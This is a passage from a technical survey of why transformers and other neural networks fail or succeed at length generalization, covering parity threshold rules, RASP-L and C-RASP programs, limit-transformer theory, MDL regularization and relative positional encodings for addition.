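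For language models, whose outputs are probabilities for the next token, they devised a measure called *long-short misalignment*. It compares a model's predictions from two overlapping pieces of the same text that end at the same point, such as the last 3,000 tokens and the last 4,000. The two predictions should usually be similar. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the measure is the average, over many texts and pairs of lengths, of:

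−Σ q log p − Σ p log q

A rule that changes its prediction merely because more context is present would have high misalignment. Across seven models released between 2021 and 2024, misalignment had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on 16,000-token texts. Its correlation with scores on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, was −0.85. Ordinary training loss correlated less strongly with both, at 0.62 and −0.55.

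The correlations come from only seven models, and Du and colleagues do not infer a cause from them. The measure also mixes disagreement with uncertainty. If p and q are identical, it equals twice the entropy of the prediction, so a more confident model scores lower than a less confident one even when length affects neither model.

Adding misalignment as a training penalty gives somewhat better evidence that it plays a causal role. With a small penalty weight (0.1), a Llama 2 model scored 26.6 on LongBench-E after 200 steps of further training, compared with 24.7 without the penalty. A weight of 0.5 did not improve the score, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 19.9. A model could reduce its misalignment by ignoring distant text, but this doesn't seem to have happened at the small weight. Its accuracy on questions about a fact at the very start of a 16,000-token text was 73%, compared with 75%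 without the penalty.

The paper's theorem for language models adds little. It bounds the error on long texts by a weighted sum of misalignment and training loss, plus a constant. At realistic training lengths that constant is about 6 or more, while the proof takes the squared difference between two outputs to be at most 2. The bound therefore holds regardless of the misalignment.

### Statistics that stand in for the computation

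Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, has a simple length-agnostic solution: go through the string, flipping a single stored bit at every 1. Anil and colleagues concluded that their transformers used a different method, which seemed to be counting all the 1s at once and comparing the total with a series of thresholds. Attention makes this easy because it can pool information from the whole string in one step.

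Write c for the number of ones, and let [c ≥ j] be 1 if c is at least j and 0 otherwise. A threshold rule for strings with up to L ones is:

h(x) = [c ≥ 1] − [c ≥ 2] + [c ≥ 3] − … ± [c ≥ L]

Each 1 in the string adds another term, alternately +1 and −1, so the total is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even counts. Beyond L ones there are no more terms to add, so with L = 20 the rule wrongly classifies a string with 23 ones as even, the same answer it gives for 20 ones. The rule relies on the training set containing few different counts. In the experiment with 30-bit strings, the counts ran only from 10 to 20, so ten thresholds were enough to separate them.

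The errors outside that range fit this account. Accuracy averaged about chance level because it swung between 0% and nearly 100% at individual counts. The models gave one fixed answer to strings with many more zeros than ones, or many more ones than zeros, and a fixed answer is correct at alternate counts. Like tests of counting tasks, this evidence comes from the models' behaviour rather than an inspection of their weights. Other rules that settle on a fixed answer outside the training range would produce the same pattern.

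Learning thresholds is also wasteful, because the one between 12 and 13 ones is no help in placing the one between 22 and 23. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* measures this lack of transfer on modular addition, the task of adding numbers and giving the remainder after division by m. Parity is the case m = 2. The paper defines a *sharing factor*:

κ = (examples needed to learn each length separately, added up) / (examples needed to learn all lengths together)

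A model that learns a single procedure for all lengths should have a κ well above 1, because examples of one length help it learn the others. For addition modulo 5, κ was around 1 or lower in transformers. It fell to 0.28 when they wrote out the running totals, meaning that learning the lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning them one by one. In LSTMs, κ was far above 1 except when they had to read the whole input before writing any running totals. κ was high where models succeeded on longer inputs and low where they failed.

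Even on parity, a transformer trained only on final answers needed 549 examples to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 bits, more than a quarter of the 2,044 strings at those lengths. An LSTM needed 21. When the maximum length was 20 bits, the LSTM needed 64 examples and the transformer did not learn the task. These figures show that transformers reuse little of what they learn at one length at other lengths. A threshold rule would explain this, but the figures aren't enough to determine which rule the transformer learned.

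Anil and colleagues found a similar substitution in a task with short computer programs. Each line set or changed a true-or-false variable, and the model had to give the final value. They trained one model on programs of 3 to 8 lines and another on the same programs with the lines shuffled, so the second model could not work through them in order. On longer programs, the model trained on intact programs did about as well as the one trained on shuffled programs. It was probably relying there on a regularity that survives shuffling, such as which operations appear, rather than on step-by-step computation.

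They also tested whether writing out the running parity after each bit would help. Models fine-tuned to do this still failed on longer strings and made mistakes even in their first few steps. Padding the inputs and outputs to a constant length, to remove the effects of stopping and unfamiliar positions, helped but did not solve the problem. At each step the model needs only the next bit and the previous result, but a longer string contains more irrelevant bits to confuse with the right one. This distraction was the main cause of the failures. When the researchers masked every token that the correct procedure ignores, the models handled the longer strings perfectly.

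## The view that simplicity selects the length-agnostic rule

A length-related rule needs a limit and a behaviour for inputs past it, which a length-agnostic rule does not. Truncated addition has to specify that only three digits count, and capped copying has to store the number ten. This extra content doesn't improve the fit to short examples, so a learner that picks the simplest consistent rule should leave it out. This view replaces the equal weights of the no-free-lunch average with a preference for short descriptions.

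### Parity in two states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it to a new state according to a table. The state it is in when the string ends determines the answer. Two states are enough to decide whether a binary string of any length contains an odd number of ones:

| State | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
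|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | no |
| Odd | Odd | Even | yes |

Now take a length-related rule that is right for strings of up to ten bits and answers "no" to anything longer. Its automaton has to keep track of how many bits it has read as well as their parity. In this table, k runs from 0 to 9:

| State | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
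| Even, k bits read | Even, k + 1 | Odd, k + 1 | no |
| Odd, k bits read | Odd, k + 1 | Even, k + 1 | yes |
| Odd, 10 bits read | Reject | Reject | yes |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | no |

The automaton has one state before the first bit ("Even, 0") and two for each count from 1 to 9, which makes 19. "Odd, 10" and "Reject" bring the total to 21. "Even, 10" needs no state of its own, because the answer from there is "no" whatever follows, as in "Reject". For a general cutoff L, the smallest automaton has 2L + 1 states.

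The two automata differ even more in description length. A table for s states lists two destinations and one answer per state, which takes about 2s log₂ s + s bits. The two-state automaton therefore takes 6 bits and the 21-state automaton about 205.

A learner that always picks the smallest consistent automaton would learn parity from the correct labels for the six strings 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A one-state automaton can't fit these labels because it gives every string the same answer, and only one two-state automaton fits them. The six examples therefore determine the learner's answers for strings of every length, even though they are consistent with 256 ways to label the three-bit strings alone.

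The size of the advantage depends on how one measures simplicity. A program in an ordinary language can store the cutoff as a number, which takes only 4 bits for ten and 10 bits for a thousand, and test it with one more line of code. The intended rule is then only slightly shorter, and for some tasks and measures a wrong rule is shorter.

Parity is about as simple as an automaton can be, yet transformers usually fail to learn a rule for it that works at all lengths. If transformers do tend to learn simple rules, those rules must be simple by some other measure.

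### Which rule a network finds easiest

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, looked for these preferences by training networks on almost no data. In one task, the training set was a single example that mapped l copies of the letter a to l copies of b. They then tested the network on inputs up to ten symbols shorter or longer. One rule that fits this example is to count, writing one b for every a. Another, a length-related rule, is to write l copies of b regardless of the input.

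They trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting points and recorded how many runs followed either rule on every test input. Because many runs followed neither rule perfectly, they also used a finer measure, the *description length* of each rule for a given network.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the outputs that a rule produces. Bob already has the inputs, and both have identical copies of the untrained network. Alice sends the training output first, and both train their copies on it. She then compresses the next output using the network's predictions, so that an output to which the network gives probability p costs −log p. Both retrain with the new example included, and the process repeats. Leaving out the fixed cost of the training output, the total is:

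L = −Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ, after training on the earlier examples)

A low total means the rule is easy for the network to continue. The table gives the total in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Network | Training length l | Runs that counted | Runs that repeated the training output | Description length, counting | Description length, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 10 | 0% | 0% | 88.3 | 48.7 |
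| LSTM without attention | 20 | 7% | 0% | 2.5 | 55.7 |
| LSTM without attention | 30 | 97% | 0% | 0.01 | 72.7 |
| LSTM without attention | 40 | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 97.5 |
| Transformer | 10 to 40 | 0% | over 97% | over 113 | under 11 |

The LSTM results fit the idea that storing a length makes a rule more complex. The rule of repeating a fixed output became more complex as that output got longer, and the LSTMs switched to counting. Transformers repeated the fixed output at every length tested, as did convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small sliding windows. In a related task, where l copies of a produced 2l copies of b, LSTMs trained at l = 10 mostly added ten, while those trained at l = 20 mostly doubled. Transformers again repeated the training output. Across the whole study, changing the network size or training settings reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 cases.

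Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a learner tends to follow the continuation with the shorter description. This supports the simplicity view less than it seems to, because the description length is calculated from the network's own predictions. If all the test outputs were sent in one block, the description length would equal the trained network's error on them. The measure detects preferences that accuracy misses, but explaining those preferences requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on training the network first.

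### Short programs for a transformer

RASP-L, which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced in 2023, is an attempt at such a measure. It is a restricted form of the RASP language, and each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. A line can transform every token separately or gather information from earlier tokens, as attention does. RASP-L doesn't allow loops or branches, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare positions and add or subtract one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input. A network that learned to halve positions up to 20 would probably need different positional encodings to do it up to 50.

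Sorting takes one line, which the network applies again for each token it writes:

next token = the smallest token in the context that is greater than the current token

Given the list 4, 12, 3, 7 and a separator that counts as lower than any number, this line writes 3, then 4, 7 and 12. The same line sorts a list of any length. A version that stopped after ten numbers would need extra code to count the numbers it had written.

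The paper's conjecture is that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution is likely to length-generalize if three conditions hold:

- **Realizability:** a single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** a short RASP-L program does so.
- **Diversity:** no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

If transformers learned the shortest program that fits the data, the last two conditions alone would guarantee success. The empirical question is whether transformers behave as if they learn that program. The paper claims only that program length predicts success, not that the trained weights contain the program.

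The researchers tested this on small transformers with learned absolute position encodings. They shifted the examples to random places in the context so that the models trained on every position. Untrained positions therefore could not explain a failure.

| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | near perfect at 150 tokens after training on up to 60 |
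| Finding the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training on only up to 10 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | yes | perfect at 50 after training on up to 40 |
| Sorting | yes | strong at 50 after training on up to 35 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | no | failed |
| Addition | no | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens |

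The two copying tasks show why the measure has to suit the network. If no symbol repeats, the network can look up the current symbol in the source and write the symbol that follows it. Transformers readily learn the mechanism that does this, called an *induction head*. If the string contains only a's and b's, the lookup finds many matches, so the network has to work out its exact position instead.

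Another experiment had the same kind of ambiguity, although all its inputs were the same length. The task was to say whether all 20 bits of a string were ones. Half of the training strings were all ones, and the rest had a single zero in the first 15 places, so the last five bits were always ones. A rule that checks only the first 15 bits fits every training example, and it is the simpler rule by one popular measure, the degree of the polynomial that computes it. But the trained transformer was 100% correct on strings with a zero in the last five places. Program length in RASP-L predicts this result, because searching the whole string for a zero takes one line, while ignoring the last five positions takes more.

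By contrast, the networks that learned truncated addition ignored a digit that had always been zero in training. The conjecture is consistent with both results, since addition in its ordinary format has no short RASP-L program.

The counting networks learned a length-agnostic rule for adding one, but their rule for stopping still depended on length to some extent. The researchers fed them random sequences to see which steps they had learned. Whatever the length, the networks almost always began with the right number and added one each time. But some emitted the end-of-sequence token too early, especially on sequences longer than those in training.

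### Changing the format of the task

A stronger test of the conjecture is to rewrite a hard task so that a short program solves it, then see whether networks succeed. Ordinary addition is awkward to express in RASP-L because the network has to find matching digits by their positions and write the leading digit first, even though that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit.

The researchers changed both. They put a letter before each digit to mark its column, and had the network write the answer starting from the units. In this format 54 + 37 = 91 becomes:

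a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9

The network now finds the digits of a column by searching for a letter, and finds the carry by comparing the last digit it wrote with the two digits above it. The column letters alone were enough for random sums, in which carries rarely travel far. On sums like 381 + 619, where every column passes on a carry, networks that wrote the answer in the usual order did not generalize at all. Most networks that wrote it in reverse were perfect on 50-digit sums once they had trained on more than 40 digits.

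For parity, the researchers again labelled each bit with a letter. The network then listed the letters of the ones, with a running plus for even or minus for odd. For the input 00110 it wrote:

a0b0c1d1e0 > + c − d +

All networks trained on inputs of up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate at 50 bits. In the experiments of Anil and colleagues, writing out the running parity had not been enough for networks to generalize to longer inputs. Here a letter identifies the right bit, so the network doesn't have to count positions, which probably explains much of the difference.

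Adding intermediate steps did not always improve length generalization. On parity, a network that first wrote the number of ones modulo 10 showed no significant length generalization. On the most-frequent-symbol task, steps that look natural to a person made the results worse, as the conjecture predicts for steps that themselves have no short program.

These experiments are the best evidence for the conjecture because the researchers could predict the effect of each change. But the changes give the network information it would otherwise have to work out. Someone who already knows which digits belong together has to add the column letters, so the network's success doesn't show that a preference for simplicity would lead it to find the columns unaided.

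Another weakness of RASP-L is that its definition is partly informal, and there is no practical way to find the shortest program for a task. "No short program" in the table means that the researchers could not write one.

### An idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealized learner. For each context size n, the learner sees the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. It considers transformers that reproduce all of these outputs, and chooses one, Tₙ, whose complexity R is within 1/n of the lowest possible:

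R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T)

R is a *regularizer*, a penalty for complexity. It adds up the number of layers and attention heads (the units that carry out attention), the numerical precision of the weights, and various measures of the size of the weight matrices. It also contains a term for position:

Σ |p₁ᵀ Kᵀ Q pⱼ|²

Here p₁ and pⱼ are the encodings of positions 1 and j, and the matrices K and Q turn them into an attention score. The sum runs over all heads, layers and positions. Training inputs never contain two tokens more than n/2 places apart, so the data do not constrain the positional scores at those distances. The penalty pushes these scores towards zero, which discourages accidental attention between distant tokens.

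The theorem describes the tasks for which this works. Huang and colleagues define a *limit transformer*, a mathematical object with an unlimited context but weights of fixed precision. In the restricted version that matters here, it can use position in two ways: through encodings that repeat with a fixed period, such as odd and even places, and through relations that reach only a fixed distance, such as "one place back". The following are then equivalent:

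1. A restricted limit transformer computes the task f at every length.
2. R(Tₙ) stays below some fixed bound for all n, and there is a number N₀ such that every Tₙ with n > N₀ is correct on all inputs up to length n.

So if 500 is beyond N₀, a learner that has seen inputs of length 500 is also right at length 1,000. The main step in the proof is a counting argument. There are only finitely many underlying algorithms below any fixed complexity, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so training on longer and longer inputs eventually rules out all the wrong ones.

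Capped parity, for example, has one rule for every cutoff, so a learner without a complexity limit can always choose a cutoff beyond the longest training string. A learner restricted to automata with at most 21 states can't choose a cutoff above 10, so strings of 11 bits rule out every capped rule it can represent.

The theorem requires more than a penalty on complexity. Huang and colleagues show this with another construction, a series of transformers that work up to length n/2 and fail at length n. The task is to predict the next token from what followed earlier occurrences of the current one, so the network has to determine which token came just before each position.

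The construction uses two heads for this. One correctly looks one place back in the first three quarters of the context, but two places back in the last quarter. The other makes that mistake in the first quarter and is correct from then on. Tokens in the first three quarters rely on the first head, and later tokens on the second. (The published proof swaps the two roles in one step, which would make the network fail on short inputs too. Exchanging them repairs it.)

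An input of length n/2 that reaches the last quarter must start after the first quarter, so the second head's mistake never matters. A longer input can cover both quarters, and then the network uses wrong information from the first.

R stays bounded along this series, so a bound on complexity does not exclude such networks by itself. Huang and colleagues exclude them by separately assuming that the learner considers only transformers in which the effect of position depends on the distance between tokens, not on where they stand in the context. This assumption restricts which rules are available, which goes beyond preferring simple ones. The restriction and the preference may be related, since the faulty network needs an extra head, and the researchers conjecture that solutions which treat all positions alike are generally simpler. When they examined five small trained transformers and the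 language model GPT-2 Small, most heads approximately had this property even though nothing in training enforced it.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize R either, though random starting weights may partly make up for this. If the network's width grows in proportion to the context, the expected size of each positional term at the start of training is at most about 3 divided by the width, so the sum of these terms stays bounded. This bound doesn't cover the rest of training, and the theorem assumes a learner that fits every short input perfectly and finds a near-minimum of R. The theorem also gives no value for N₀, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute the required training length in general.

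### What counting programs can express

To find out which tasks the theorem covers, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small language based on counting. A program can count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

A = number of a's so far

B = number of b's so far

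accept if B + 1 ≤ A

Every C-RASP program has an equivalent restricted limit transformer, so the idealized learner eventually finds it. Unlike RASP-L, C-RASP is fully defined, so it is possible to prove that some tasks, including parity, have no C-RASP program. Roughly, a fixed program makes a fixed number of comparisons, while the correct answer changes with every additional 1. The threshold rule from the parity experiments of Anil and colleagues needs one comparison per possible count, so C-RASP can express it for up to 20 ones, or up to 200 with a longer program, but no program covers all lengths. By this measure, the length-related rule is the only kind of parity rule that a transformer can learn in a single pass.

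Huang and colleagues also prove that restricted limit transformers cannot copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. If you cut an input of 2N tokens in half, the second half can use at most about C log N bits of information from the first, where C doesn't depend on N. But copying an arbitrary string requires all N symbols.

The predictions matched experiments closely. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages from an earlier benchmark, 13 have a C-RASP program, and the transformers generalized on exactly those 13. One of the tasks they failed, checking whether the last symbol other than e is a b, is trivial for an automaton.

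However, the researchers chose training settings that worked on inputs up to length 100. The results therefore show that suitable training on short inputs can produce the intended rule when a program exists, but not that it will do so without longer examples to guide the choice of settings.

Later work has strengthened the connection. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a complete test for whether a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize) has a C-RASP program. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the language. Its answer can differ for languages that look almost the same. Transformers behave very differently on strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa than on strings built from ab and aabb, although the two languages have very similar automata. Membership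 in C-RASP predicted success better than earlier classifications did. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework the most predictive one its authors know of.

### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought changes which rules are simple, because the model can store intermediate results in the text. A transformer with a chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this ability remains when the model must also learn the steps from short examples and continue them correctly on long ones, in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*.

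They prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, chains of thought with a C-RASP program solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The same class already limits transformers without a chain of thought. The two main obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times.

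Kraus and colleagues get around both by changing the format. They give each storage location its own label, a *signpost token*, and let the number of labels grow with the problem. They also have the model record a value only when it changes, writing both the old and the new value. Suppose a cell goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again. The record contains two changes into 1 and one change out of it, so the cell now holds 1. The model can find the current value by comparing these counts, without locating the latest entry.

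With these two devices, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at all lengths. The number of written steps grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and input length. The proof uses an extension of C-RASP to unlimited vocabularies, which *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) links to limit transformers.

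Parity doesn't need signposts. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. Each step only compares two counts, so a C-RASP program exists for this procedure. Transformers with 25 million weights, trained in this format on inputs of length up to 30, remained accurate up to length 60, while a conventional chain of thought failed. On the harder task of tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further.

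As with addition, people supplied the format. The method needs an unlimited vocabulary in principle, but in practice a model with a context of N tokens needs only about N/2 signposts. The method also assumes that someone can describe the task as a series of labelled changes. This is easy for a Turing machine, but it is often unclear how to do it for a real problem.

### Building the preference into training

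If ordinary training doesn't reliably favour simple rules, developers could add the preference explicitly. A common way of doing so is to penalize large weights. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares. Another is the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), which chooses the network H that minimizes

|H| + |D : H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D : H| the number needed to describe the training data with its help.

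Which network counts as simple can depend on which of these penalties is used. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, encode each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and has a short code, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and has a long one. L1 and L2 penalize the second weight less, although it can store more information. In principle, the digits of one small weight could encode an entire training set. Unlike the usual penalties on weight size, the penalty in Huang and colleagues' theorem avoids this because it also increases with precision.

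Abudy and colleagues tested whether each objective would leave a correct solution alone. They started from recurrent networks that already solved a task perfectly at every length, and let a search procedure look for networks with a better score. One task was to predict the symbols of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

| Penalty | Size of the selected network | Test loss above the optimum |
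|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 139 bits | 0.0% |
| MDL | 139 bits | 0.1% |
| L1 | 460 bits | 0.2% |
| L2 | 600 bits | 11.4% |
| No penalty, but a size limit | 430 bits | 13.0% |

MDL left the starting network's size unchanged and its performance almost unchanged. The other objectives favoured larger networks that fitted the training sample slightly better and new strings worse. On matched parentheses, L1 raised the test loss by 7.5% and L2 by 10.7%, while MDL raised it by 0.1%. Gradient descent also moved networks away from the correct solution under L1, L2 or no penalty.

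Earlier studies had found the same on the a-and-b task. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), MDL gave the best possible training and test loss, while a network selected with L2 assigned zero probability to some correct symbols. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) showed that the correct solution is not an optimum of the common objectives, even with L1, L2 or early stopping, so more thorough training would not help.

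This is good evidence that a suitable measure of simplicity can protect the intended rule, and that weight size is often not that measure. It is weaker evidence that learners can find the rule, since Abudy and colleagues started from the correct solution. MDL also doesn't work with gradient descent, because the length of a fraction's code changes in jumps. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks at random and keeps the best. They applied it to very small recurrent networks, not transformers.

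Even MDL does not always keep the perfect solution. For strings with two kinds of bracket, it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. With this amount of training data, the smaller network had the shorter total description, because it needed only about 9 more bits to describe the data and was itself 252 bits shorter.

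## The view that the architecture must exclude length-related rules

A learner that prefers simple rules can still learn truncated addition. The architectural view is that designers should make such rules impossible to express. Truncated addition has to treat the fourth column differently from the third, and a network that receives only the distances between digits cannot identify the fourth column. If it correctly adds the columns it was trained on, it has to add the others in the same way. This would work whatever rules the training procedure prefers, without anyone having to choose a measure of simplicity. It also supplies the assumption that the no-free-lunch theorem makes necessary, that all columns are alike. Cai, Shin and Song's recursive networks, which reset their memory at each call, were an early design of this kind.

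### How absolute positions lead to truncated addition

Xu and colleagues derive the formula for truncated addition column by column. Number the columns from the units, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i. The answer digit is:

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry from column i − 1) mod 10

With an absolute encoding, the network can learn a separate version of this function for every column. Suppose the training numbers have at most n digits. The examples for columns 1 to n cover every pair of digits and every carry, so the network learns those versions correctly. In column n + 1, both input digits are always zero, so the answer digit is the incoming carry, 0 or 1. From column n + 2 onwards, the answer digit is always 0. A network that keeps following these patterns on longer numbers performs truncated addition.

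The experiments match this very closely. A six-layer transformer was trained on 100,000 sums in which the longer number had four digits. On sums of five to nine digits, its answers then agreed with truncated addition 100% of the time. Training on six-digit numbers moved the truncation point to six digits.

Transformers with trainable positional encodings can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, so the network could have represented the correct rule. Xu and colleagues use this theorem to argue that the failure comes from what the network learned rather than from a limit on its expressive power.

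Their derivation has a gap, though. The training examples show how to respond to a zero in column n + 1, but not to a 7. Ignoring the 7 is only one possibility, and the proof assumes it. Results on simplified transformers help explain why training leads to a model that ignores it. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer linear model, even a tiny amount of weight decay (which shrinks all weights) drives the encodings of positions that hold only padding to zero. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* reaches a similar conclusion for another linear model that starts from very small weights, without assuming weight decay. In both cases the trained network ignores the new positions.

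Gaps in the training data can cause errors in shorter sums in the same way. Xu and colleagues point out that if every training number began with a 6 or higher, adding the leading digits would always produce a carry. The network would then learn to put a 1 in the next column, even in front of short sums that don't need one.

### How far relative distances carry addition

With a relative encoding, the network applies the same function to every column, because moving both numbers to the left leaves the distances between their digits unchanged. The remaining difficulty is working out whether a column receives a carry. The column to its right produces one if its digits add up to 10 or more, and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to exactly 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one from the next column to the right, and so on.

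A network trained on n-digit numbers has learned to look back over at most n − 1 columns. It can go wrong only when all of those columns add up to 9. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits do so, which gives a probability of:

(1/10)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/10ⁿ⁻¹

Xu and colleagues state that the failure probability on longer numbers is below this value. After training on five-digit numbers, it would be less than 1 in 10,000.

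However, their proof considers a single answer digit, and a long sum has many. After training on five digits, a 50-digit sum has 46 answer digits that could depend on a carry from outside the window, so the bound for the whole sum is 46 in 10,000, or about 0.5%. In a sum of 50,000 digits, a run of four columns that each add up to 9 is almost certain to occur somewhere. The network's rule is therefore still length-related, but what it limits is the length of a chain of carries, and long chains are rare. (A network that writes its answer from the units upwards can avoid the problem, because it can work out the last carry from the digit it has just written.)

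Sabbaghi and colleagues saw the predicted weakness in networks trained on up to five digits. Accuracy fell considerably as the chains of nines grew longer, but long series of ordinary carries lowered it only slightly.

Xu and colleagues did not train networks with relative encodings themselves. They cite a 2023 study by Jelassi and colleagues, in which networks went from five-digit to 20-digit sums, and a 2024 study by McLeish and colleagues, in which networks trained on up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers. The success in the 2023 study was only partial. One of its architectures, whose figures Duan and colleagues reproduce, scored 99.9% at ten digits, 97.2% at 15 and 21.3% at 20. Sabbaghi and colleagues went from five-digit sums to sums of nearly 50 digits, with large fluctuations, but they used a small set of longer sums to choose which saved version of the network to keep. Their result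 therefore shows that such a network can learn addition from short sums, but not that short sums are enough to identify the version that has learned it.

### Remainders after division by 100 and 101

The same theory explains why a network that drops digits can still give correct remainders for 100 but not for 101. Split each number into its last n digits and the rest, so that a = A × 10ⁿ + a₀ and b = B × 10ⁿ + b₀. A network that drops the front parts A and B leaves out (A + B) × 10ⁿ. Its answer is still correct if this amount is a multiple of the modulus p. After removing the factors that p shares with 10ⁿ, the condition is that A + B must be a multiple of:

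p′ = p / gcd(p, 10ⁿ)

If p is 100 and n is at least 2, then p′ is 1 and the condition always holds. Otherwise it holds for about one pair in p′, provided that A + B can be as large as p′. Xu and colleagues tested this prediction on networks with absolute encodings, trained mostly on four-digit numbers:

| Modulus | Predicted accuracy on longer numbers | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
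|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| 101 | 0% at 5 digits, then 0.99% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 201 | 0% at 5 and 6 digits, then 0.50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last row is the most informative. For six-digit numbers, A and B have two digits each, so their sum is at most 198 and can't be a multiple of 201. With a seventh digit, the sum can be a multiple of 201, and accuracy rises from zero to half a percent. This is hard to explain unless the network ignores the extra digits.

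Relative distances aren't enough for the modulo-101 task. A 1 in the units column contributes 1 to the remainder, while in the next three columns it contributes 10, 100 and 91, so shifting the numbers changes the answer in a way that depends on the column. The network could work out a digit's column from its distance to the end of the number, but longer numbers include distances that didn't occur in training.

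Multiplication causes a different problem, because no fixed set of distances covers all the pairs of columns it needs. Column k of the product draws on every pair of columns i and j with i + j = k + 1, which is one pair for the units, two for the tens and more for each further column.

### Giving equivalent positions the same encoding

Sabbaghi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general recipe. Their networks attach an adjustable vector p(i, j) to each pair of positions, which affects how much attention one position pays to the other. If two pairs of positions do the same job in a task, they should share one vector. In addition, moving everything by t places changes nothing, so:

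p(i, j) = p(i + t, j + t)

The vector can then depend only on the distance i − j, which makes the encoding relative. An example that trains the vector for "one place back" in the second column also trains it for the fortieth.

Multiplying a long number by a short one has another symmetry. Each digit of the short number acts in the same way on every digit of the long one, whatever that digit's position. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore gave each digit of the short number a single constant vector, which they call *uniform positional encoding*, and kept relative distances for everything else. They trained networks to multiply three-digit numbers by numbers of up to five digits. At 16 digits, these networks kept 90% of their original accuracy, while networks with only a relative encoding failed.

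In the same study, the researchers tried to teach the symmetry through examples. They shifted training sums to the left by adding the same number of zeros to the end of both numbers, and trained a network with absolute encodings on the result. It scored 99.7% on shifted sums but only 81% on ordinary ten-digit ones. Its weakest digit was the units digit, at 90%, although it handled single-digit sums well. In the shifted examples, the units column always held zeros whenever a column above the fifth was in use, so the network could learn a link between the two that has nothing to do with addition. This is good evidence that building in a symmetry can work better than teaching it through examples, but the experiment tested only this way of constructing the examples.

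### When the distance itself depends on length

A relative encoding helps with addition only if matching digits always stand the same distance apart. Sabbaghi and colleagues ensured this by padding every number to a fixed length. Without padding, the distance varies. Write 54 + 317 with the digits of each number reversed:

start 4 5 + 7 1 3 =

The two tens digits, 5 and 1, are three places apart. If the first number had six digits, they would be seven places apart, a distance that never occurs in shorter sums.

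*RPE-Square*, a positional encoding that *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* introduces, measures each digit from a landmark instead. The 5 is two places after the start symbol, and the 1 is two places after the plus sign. The difference between these two distances is zero, and it stays zero however long the numbers are. The encoding of tokens i and j is:

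Σ w(j, l) × w(i, k) × R[(j − l) − (i − k)]

The sum runs over possible landmarks k and l. R holds one adjustable value for each difference of distances, and the weights w come from attention, so the network can learn which tokens to use as landmarks.

In the paper's tests, networks with RPE-Square that learned to copy strings of one to five symbols also copied strings of six to ten. Networks trained on four-digit addition were nearly perfect on five-digit addition after 200,000 training steps. Networks with an ordinary relative encoding failed on both tasks. These are small tests, and a single extra digit is weak evidence of a length-agnostic rule.

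### Directing the network's attention

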